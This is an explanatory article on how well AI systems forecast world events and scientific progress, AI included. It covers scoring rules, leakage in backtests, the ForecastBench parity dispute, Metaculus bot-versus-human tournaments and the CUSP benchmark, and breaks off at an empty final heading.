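# Can AI systems help forecast the future of AI?

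## Forecasts, scenarios and how each is judged

People now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about the future. Some of these questions are about AI itself, including when a system will pass a given test, how fast the technology will improve, and what it will do to jobs or politics. Anyone who has to plan around AI would like better answers than human experts have managed to agree on, and a model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon. How much to trust them depends first on what kind of answer the person asked for.

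A forecast is a probability, quantity or date for a stated outcome, such as the probability that an AI system will pass test X by date Y. People can later score it against what happened. A scenario describes how a possible future could come about, such as how the world might change after an AI system passes test X. Its writer offers it to widen or test people's thinking, not as the most likely outcome.

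Forecasts and scenarios need to be judged differently. A scenario is useful because its details show readers who does what and what follows, but every added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of happening as told, so nearly all scenarios worth reading would fail if judged as forecasts. Judging a forecast by whether it "made people think", however, would skip the only check that could show it to be wrong, which is comparing it with what happened. Organisations often combine forecasts and scenarios with scans of emerging change to prepare decisions, which they call foresight work.

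### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters mostly use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions, where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who claims to know nothing and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

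Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% receives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 100% and a cautious forecast of 60% both receive an average penalty of 0.20. Statisticians call a score like this strictly proper because forecasters can get the best expected result only by reporting what they believe.

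Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. A forecast usually starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. A forecaster who knows only the base rate b will score b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider a set of questions made up half of coin flips and half of such rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.10. Anyone worried about unlikely but drastic turns in AI would want the first forecaster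 to rank higher.

Calibration is a separate measure of how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. This matters to people who weigh a probability against a cost, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her list is clearly more useful.

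Most readers find Brier scores hard to interpret, and by early March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments for people and machines, had moved its leaderboard to a rescaled version called the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A perfect Brier score of 0 gives an index of 100%. Forecasting 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50%, and being certain and wrong every time gives 0%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who puts 51% on everything that happens and 49% on everything that does not favors the correct outcome every time but has an index of only 51%.

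FRI first claimed in its post that the index was also strictly proper, but withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, so anyone who thinks an event more likely than not gets the best expected score by saying 100%. This incentive to exaggerate weakens as the number of questions grows, and with ten independent questions the best forecast is already very close to the honest one. Because FRI averages the Brier scores before converting them, the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.

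### From language model to AI forecaster

A language model on its own is poorly equipped to forecast current affairs because its training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gives 31 May 2024 as the cutoff for its reasoning model o3. To turn a model into an AI forecaster, developers add a scaffold, which is a program that gives the model prompts, steps to follow and tools, most importantly search.

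In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, which they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the same question independently. Each copy chooses its own searches, using earlier results to guide later ones, and then gives a probability. Single runs were erratic. One might miss a key article, and another might rely too much on the wrong base rate. Averaging the forecasts removes much of this noise, and the plain mean was hard to beat. Having another model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure was less accurate than taking the mean, because that model gave outliers too much weight. A supervisor model that looks for disagreements and runs extra searches to resolve them did help. Language models also give probabilities too close to 50%, so that something worth 85% may come out at 60%, and the system's last step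 is to correct this with a method called Platt scaling.

Search improved the Bridgewater model's Brier score from 0.123 to about 0.114 on questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing tournament introduced in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The model's developers reported those figures themselves, using past questions, but newer models show the same pattern. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions with and without search. Search raised the Brier Index of all eight, by 3.4 points on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, at 55.0, but with it the model read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, started at 51.4, read far more and finished almost level with Claude Opus 5.5.

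The choice of search service also affects a model's score. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) found that swapping one commercial service for another changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models tested. A score reported with only the model's name therefore leaves out much of what produced it.

### Live tests and backtests

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that nobody can know yet, wait, and score the forecasts as the outcomes become known. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard. But it can take months or years, and by then the model may be obsolete. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask questions whose answers they already know and try to limit the model to information available on some past date. If information about the outcome still reaches the model, which is called leakage,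 the score overstates the model's forecasting ability.

Later information can leak into a test through the model's own training. Developers state training cutoffs as guidance for users and don't guarantee them. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the date of a Biden–Xi meeting in mid-November. They allow that it may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models being unable to judge reliably which period their knowledge comes from.

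Search can also leak the answer. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a model has to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A harmless query about Google's share price can bring up an article that states the result, even with a date limit on the search, because search engines often misjudge when a site published or last updated a page. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of the search results in their tests leaked information. At that rate, an agent that reads sixty results on a question will meet one leak on average.

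Tao and colleagues measured the exposure by recording what four search services returned for 150 open questions, then rerunning the same queries with date filters after the questions had settled. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results nearly gave away the outcome. Even if a page hasn't changed, its search rank can hint at later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

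The choice of questions can also leak the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025, using only questions that already have answers, asks whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. The answer must be no, because a yes could not have been known before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test set, and at least 10% in another, leaked their answers in this way.

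A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a backtest score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.36. If a half-remembered news item pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive the general rule that a pull of size w leaves (1 − w)² of the original error. They also prove that scores alone cannot reveal how much leakage a backtest contains. The usual check compares a model's results before and after its cutoff and treats better results on the older questions as a sign of leakage. But a model also has legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff, and because that knowledge goes stale, the model can do worse on later questions even without leakage. Four of five leading models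 failed a version of the check on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, where memorisation was impossible. To measure leakage, a tester needs something from outside the backtest, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers.

Some newer designs are meant to be as fast as a backtest without the leaks. Wang and colleagues gave their agents an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date, and live web pages that another model had screened for information from after that date. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from search, so most of that gain cannot have come from later information leaking through search. Tao and colleagues store search results while questions are open and replay them to models afterwards.

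The two designs produced different results when AI forecasters were compared with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. The leading agents roughly matched the market on 54 questions in the test by Wang and colleagues, but every model did worse than the market in the test by Tao and colleagues. The second test had the firmer guarantee against leaks, but it also gave agents less freedom, since they could read only what somebody else's queries had retrieved. It is hard to tell which difference matters more.

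### Three tests of usefulness

The simplest way to judge a forecast is to compare its accuracy with that of a simple baseline. The simplest baseline is to answer 50% to every question. Using a base rate or a straight line through past data takes little more work, and where a market exists, a forecaster can copy its price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) applies this last comparison to ForecastBench. Even the constant 50% is harder to beat than it looks. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached a Brier Index of 58.4, or about 31% less squared error than the constant 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than the constant 50%, with or without search.

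Unlike forecasts, scenarios should be judged by the range of possibilities they cover. One outcome cannot show that a scenario was good or bad. But a set of scenarios can still fail, either because it omits the kind of future that then occurs or because its scenarios are all versions of the same story. The second fault, called homogeneity, is a particular worry when the same model writes the whole set.

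Forecasts and scenarios can also be judged by how they affect the judgement of the people who use them. An accurate forecast adds nothing if its readers already knew as much, and it can do harm if they come to rely on the model in cases where it is wrong. A vivid scenario may broaden a discussion, or it may convince everyone that the future it describes is the likely one. Scoring the model does not measure these effects, so evaluators have to compare people who had its help with people who did not.

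### Why AI is an awkward subject

AI changes a great deal between a model's cutoff and the day someone consults it. One of Wang and colleagues' questions, with a forecast date of 1 July 2026, was whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by the end of September. Two of the forecasters were GPT-6 models. If their instructions had revealed which model they were, that would have largely revealed the answer, a form of leakage that few other subjects could produce.

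Outcomes in AI are also correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering a batch of questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who assumes one candidate will win the presidential election, and answers every question on that assumption, is much more likely to rank first than one who averages over both results. Karger and colleagues include questions about pairs of events partly to test whether forecasters account for such correlations. In AI, a good or bad year at two or three companies could decide dozens of questions about test scores, revenue and chips. Fifty correct answers about one year's progress might then reflect a single lucky guess, and a model biased towards predicting rapid progress would score very well in a fast year even if it had no skill.

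The tests used to judge forecasts also go out of date. Systems reach the top of a test, or its makers find mistakes and issue a corrected version, and attention moves to something harder. A question about whether a system will pass a particular test by a particular date may then depend on which version counts, or it may resolve cleanly when passing is no longer good evidence of what the system can do. This is a bigger problem for longer-range questions, because anyone writing one about 2030 has to guess which tests people will still be using.

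## Tournaments on world events

During 2026, the best AI forecasters roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in live tournaments. The questions covered politics, economics, sport and other public events, and most of the scored questions resolved within a few months. Two organisations produced most of the evidence, both using live tests rather than backtests. FRI runs ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems alongside superforecasters, people selected for their top records in earlier tournaments. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives the same questions to AI systems and a team of professional forecasters.

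### How ForecastBench compares AI systems with people

FRI issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data such as economic statistics, share prices, riot counts and Wikipedia tables. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One from the same round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and the end of September. Each half counts equally towards a forecaster's overall score.

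On the main leaderboard, developers may use any tools. FRI gives them a recent value of each data series and, for market questions, the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. It waits 50 days before ranking a new system, so that enough questions have resolved.

The comparison with people is indirect. The leaderboard still uses answers that 39 superforecasters gave to one set of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust scores for question difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score therefore shows how much better or worse a forecaster did than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, relying on the questions that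 different forecasters have in common.

This can make the comparison between the two sides very indirect. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had not answered any of the questions that the superforecasters had answered, so the two were compared through other models that linked the two sets of questions. GPT-4.5 was then the best AI system on the leaderboard, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. A linear extrapolation of earlier progress gave November 2026 as the date of parity, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

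### The claim of parity and the case against it

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed already. Its announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, named several systems that FRI could no longer distinguish statistically from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above them in preliminary results. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they more often need judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions depend more on looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do well.

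The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind submissions were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead, and warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

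The main reply, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, appeared eight days later. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial stake in the answer. It objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment cited randomised research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

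FRI concedes that the human scores are old and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Their age matters less on market questions, where FRI measures each side against the market on the questions that side answered, so the comparison does not need a chain of other models. Dominus, who wrote the August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench's market scores under a pseudonym, checked whether the superforecasters had been lucky in their mix of market questions and found that correcting for the mix barely changed their score. That check does not cover the dataset questions, where the comparison depends on the chain.

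The complaint about working conditions is harder to answer. FRI compares AI systems with the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of pooling opinions but not what people would gain from arguing with one another or revising their forecasts as news comes in. If FRI runs the new round in the same way, the complaint will still apply.

Good Judgment also criticised the questions. FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both can largely be answered from sports and climate records, so Good Judgment considers them really dataset questions. Its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which there is little data. Figures from Dominus lend the criticism some support, since the price on about half of the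 market questions was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little to judge.

The last objection was that AI systems might repeat the market prices they are given. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5 did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of 122 matched the price exactly. Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the new leaders did the same.

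Dominus then compared every entry on ForecastBench with the market. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, since some of the 527 would look like successes by luck. FRI's baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index for market questions without seeing the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

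Two entries came close to beating the market. On average, Cassi's squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower. Each result would pass an ordinary significance test on its own. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge them separately because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark regardless of their score. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled out its system for already leading on market questions, and that lead may have been partly luck. Still, a system that only copied market prices could at best have matched the market, so copying alone does not explain Cassi's score.

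The analysis also used a slightly harder test than its wording suggests. Dominus writes about the price that forecasters were shown, but the significance tests use the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. FRI told Dominus that this is the right comparison for systems with tools. The later price is also more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price shown. A few more entries might pass against the older price, but most would still fail. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the older price would have.

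Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system only matched the market and relied on market trackers in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters held their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. However, this is a backtest on one narrow kind of question, and a forecast of 100% scores only slightly better than one of 92% if it is right but much worse if it is wrong.

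ForecastBench therefore supports a limited version of the parity claim. The best AI systems do about as well as a group of superforecasters did in 2024 under conditions that did not suit the superforecasters, and most AI systems do not improve on a market price. Supporting a stronger claim would require people and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time.

### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

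Metaculus has run such a comparison since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 season, 173 AI forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions that resolved between January and May. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It picked the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions and combined their forecasts into one, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. It combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way and scored the two teams against each other.

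A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals'. If the professionals gave 80% to something that then happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%.

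| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The professionals won three of the first four seasons clearly, and Metaculus saw no sign that the bots were catching up. When Good Judgment replied to FRI in July 2026, it could still say that Metaculus's professionals had led every comparison by a large margin. That stopped being true in September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results. The professionals' lead was smaller still in the summer, at 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least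 that large in about 94% of such tournaments.

The spring interval excludes a professional lead of more than about five points, and a year earlier the lead was about twenty. The seasons used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be luck. This does not prove that the teams are equal, and Metaculus warned against reading its spring result as a tie. The bots were also compared with current professionals, who may have had AI help themselves, since some top forecasters now use it in their research.

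Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In summer, Wilson found that four of the ten did, and that professionals took six of the top ten places. The teams came out much closer partly because combining bots improves their scores. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undoes the gain, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

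The individual table also exaggerates the professionals' lead somewhat, because Metaculus ranks by total points and many bots skip questions. A bot from the startup Preseen answered 71 of the 99 questions in spring and finished fifteenth, although it averaged more points per question than six of the professionals. It may have been lucky in the questions it answered, which is why Metaculus uses totals. Metaculus considers the comparison between teams more reliable.

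The results do not show whether AI systems will surpass the best humans by a wide margin. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is due to chance and people are already near the limit. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a good test of whether human ability marks a ceiling for AI. The post predicts that the answer will be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. The tiny change between spring and summer is consistent with a ceiling, but also with steady progress hidden by noise.

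### Why AI systems won the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The result may seem to conflict with the summer FutureEval results, in which four professionals beat every bot.

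The two contests differed in their human entrants and their scoring. Metaculus chose its ten professionals for their ability, while the hundreds of people who entered the Cup were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Cup entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, so frequent updates helped, and a bot can make them around the clock. FutureEval scores each forecast at a single moment. Nobody has published a measure of how much the scoring difference helped the bots.

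Luck also plays a large part in the Cup, which has only about fifty questions. Partway through the summer contest, Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the humans and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to fortieth. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win. Telling the Future, a forecasting newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compared these contests to exhibition matches. The winning bot was also leading a separate Metaculus tournament for AI systems only at the time of its victory, which is some further evidence of its skill. Across the Cup and FutureEval, the best bots and the best people are close enough that their order can change with the entrants, the scoring and the season.

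Some developers point to their betting profits instead. The Hindustan Times reported that one of the people behind Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with the finding that no ForecastBench entry reliably beats the market, because ForecastBench requires an answer to every question, while a trader can wait for the few prices that look wrong. Astral Codex Ten adds that bots can search hundreds of markets for small mistakes, which few people have time to do. The trader himself did not expect to repeat his result, because his bot had already taken most of the easy profits. Successful traders are also more likely than unsuccessful ones to talk about their results, so a few large profits are weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are in general.

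### How the best systems work

The leading systems use standard language models in a long research process. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards outdated or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus reports this description from the bot's maker but doesn't claim that any part of the method explains the win. The best open-source entry, nostreambot, takes the median forecast of models from several companies. Its maker includes xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts tend to differ from those of the other models, which makes their errors more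 likely to cancel out.

Astral Codex Ten gives an example of such a system. Its author asked a bot from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The bot used subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of the task, and cited 212 sources. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. It reasoned that halving the rate would require several difficult things, including vaccines against more than 200 viruses and public willingness to use preventive treatments for a mild illness. Preseen's bot estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement suggests that the bot reasons much as a skilled person would, but nobody can score the answers until 2040.

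The results of Metaculus's own bots show that these extra steps have come to matter more. The bots all use one simple prompt, with instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. The prompt also includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". A bot built this way won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten and only one reached the top twenty. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the series, estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. It also reports that winning bots used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, compared with one for the others. This is only a correlation, and developers who add sources may also be more careful in other ways.

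Human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. The newsletter Telling the Future argues that AI systems are fast enough to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed research. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. The newsletter also lists persistent faults in bots. They cannot open some web pages that people can read, they sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and they miss connections that other forecasters would make.

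Developers can also rerun a bot on snapshots of past data with different instructions to see whether its forecasts would have improved, which they can't do with a person who already knows the outcome. But if later information leaks into these backtests, a developer may keep a change that only seemed to help. Some companies also add unusual data. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, a British startup, gives its system datasets from behind paywalls, and that Preseen is trying to score the track records of news pundits. It is unclear how much such data helps. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Cup, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

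### What the tournaments leave out

Neither FRI's July results nor Metaculus's spring analysis gives separate scores for AI questions. AI was one of 17 categories in the spring FutureEval tournament, but only 99 questions were answered by both professionals and bots. If these were spread evenly, each category would have about six, too few for a useful comparison. Some AI questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public, are also more about company news than about what AI systems can do.

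Metaculus broke down its spring results by question type. The bot team scored −2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 numerical ones. The samples are small, and Metaculus advises against giving the differences much weight. The clearest hint of a difference by subject is in finance, where Preseen's bot beat all the human entrants in a Metaculus tournament. Astral Codex Ten guessed in July that bots were very slightly better than people in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere.

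Most of the evidence also concerns short-range questions. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months, and the Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench includes some much longer questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but a question affects the score only once it has resolved. Of the 90 market questions in the superforecasters' 2024 set, 57 had counted toward the score by August 2026. The Cassi entry in the analysis by Dominus is dated 10 May 2026. If it began forecasting then, the July claim of parity rested, for that entry, on questions that resolved in under ten weeks.

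Success at forecasting a few months ahead may not carry over to forecasting several years ahead. Events further ahead are harder to forecast, though the best forecasters lose less accuracy than others do. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-range forecasts among the field's open problems, along with conditional forecasts and forecasts of AI progress, which human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

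## Predicting scientific advances, including advances in AI

Forecasting questions are harder to write about science than about elections or share prices, because nobody has a list of the discoveries that researchers might make next year. For *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and wrote questions about them as if they had not happened yet. Their benchmark, CUSP, is therefore mostly a backtest. It includes 1,141 papers on AI, enough to produce separate scores for the field, which the tournament results did not include.

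The advances in the natural sciences come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Most of those in AI come from weekly lists of top papers and from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers. The researchers ranked the Hugging Face papers by readers' votes and citations. They also added 59 records from the leaderboards of well-known AI tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each abstract into questions, leaving out any new names that might give the answer away, and xAI's Grok-3 then checked the questions and rejected about a quarter of them. An advance can appear in up to four kinds of task:

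- Will it happen? One paper from October 2025 reported a thin film that blocked electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels. The model has to say whether any method will achieve this by that month. In a second version GPT-4o raised the figure to 75 decibels, which makes the expected answer no.
- By which method? The model chooses among four short descriptions. For AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, the right choice was a diffusion model, a network that starts from noise and refines it step by step into a structure.
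- How would you do it? The model gets only the problem and proposes its own solution, which another model marks.
- When? The model names a month. The score is e^(−0.1d), where d is the number of months by which it is wrong, so the right month scores 1, an error of three months 0.74 and an error of a year 0.30.

### Good at methods, poor at outcomes

Six models answered the questions without search. The table gives their results on all the events, including those from before each model's knowledge cutoff.

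| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Will it happen? | Which method? | Timing score | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.9% | 81.9% | 0.241 | 17.4 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 51.3% | 72.4% | 0.239 | 15.7 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.1% | 59.4% | 0.288 | 17.9 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 0.178 | 35.9 months late |
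| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 51.8% | 47.1% | 0.300 | 27.5 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 0.500 | 4.9 months late |

Every model did better on the method questions than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 still chose the right method 79.2% of the time for advances published after its cutoff, so its later cutoff doesn't fully explain its lead. It was right 49.1% of the time about whether those same advances would happen. The expected answer to 3,656 of the 6,411 yes-or-no questions is no, because more altered questions than original ones passed the checks. Answering no every time would have scored 57.0%, higher than any of the models.

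This sounds worse than it is, because the yes-or-no questions require a precision that even an excellent forecaster could hardly achieve. Someone who knows that shielding materials are improving quickly might reasonably say yes to both 70 and 75 decibels, and would get one of the two right. To get both right, she would have to predict the result almost to the decibel. She could show some knowledge by giving the harder target a slightly lower probability, but the test allows only yes-or-no answers.

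Some of the expected answers may also be wrong. Grok-3 checked that the original abstract did not support the altered claim, but another laboratory could still have achieved what the claim described. On a sample of 500 events, the researchers let GPT-5.4 search the web, including pages published after the event, and it got only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions right. In one case it had to say whether an AI system would reach 90% on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing computer code, by June 2025. It found scores of about 85%, reasoned that progress was fast, and answered yes, making a forecast when it could have looked up the outcome. Because a model can score this low even when it can search for the answers, a score of about 50% without search is weak evidence about its ability to forecast.

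The models strongly favored one answer on the yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.3 answered yes to 93% of the original questions and about 91% of the altered ones, while GPT-OSS-20B answered yes to only 18% of the original questions. Someone who asked either model whether an advance would happen by a given date would mostly learn which way that model leans. They could not have relied on the models' stated confidence to detect the problem, since GPT-5.4's confidence averaged 70% on questions where it was right half the time. On the choice of method, its confidence was much closer to its accuracy (85% versus 82%).

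One weakness of the method questions is that they assume the problem will soon be solved, so a model only has to choose which of four approaches suits it. The model may also identify the real method because its style differs from that of the three GPT-4o invented, which would raise its score without any foresight.

Proposing a method without a list to choose from was much harder. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.04 out of 10, and no other model exceeded 4.18. That average combines four marks, of which the most important for forecasting is how closely the proposal resembled what the researchers did. GPT-5.4 got 3.3 for resemblance, and the others got between 2.1 and 2.3. In the marking guide, 3 to 4 means the proposal is in roughly the right area but lacks the key specifics. All six models got higher marks for technical detail than for resemblance, so their proposals seemed closer to the actual research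 than they were.

Some predictions were close. When asked in general terms how a model might write a complete software project by September 2025, GPT-5.4 proposed first building a graph of the project's requirements, files and dependencies, and then writing code to fit it. A paper published that month, just after the model's cutoff, used much the same method. However, the marks are rough. The answers were marked by GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller relative of the top-scoring model, and its marks on 60 answers had a correlation of only 0.34 with human experts' marks.

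A related benchmark points to the same weakness. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a paper into four predictions: who will work together, which earlier results they will build on, what they will contribute and how much impact it will have. Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark, linked these steps to simulate twelve months of AI research. The simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the real ones, which Ai2 traced to how the model writes the contribution, not to its choice of teams or earlier work.

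### How the models did on AI

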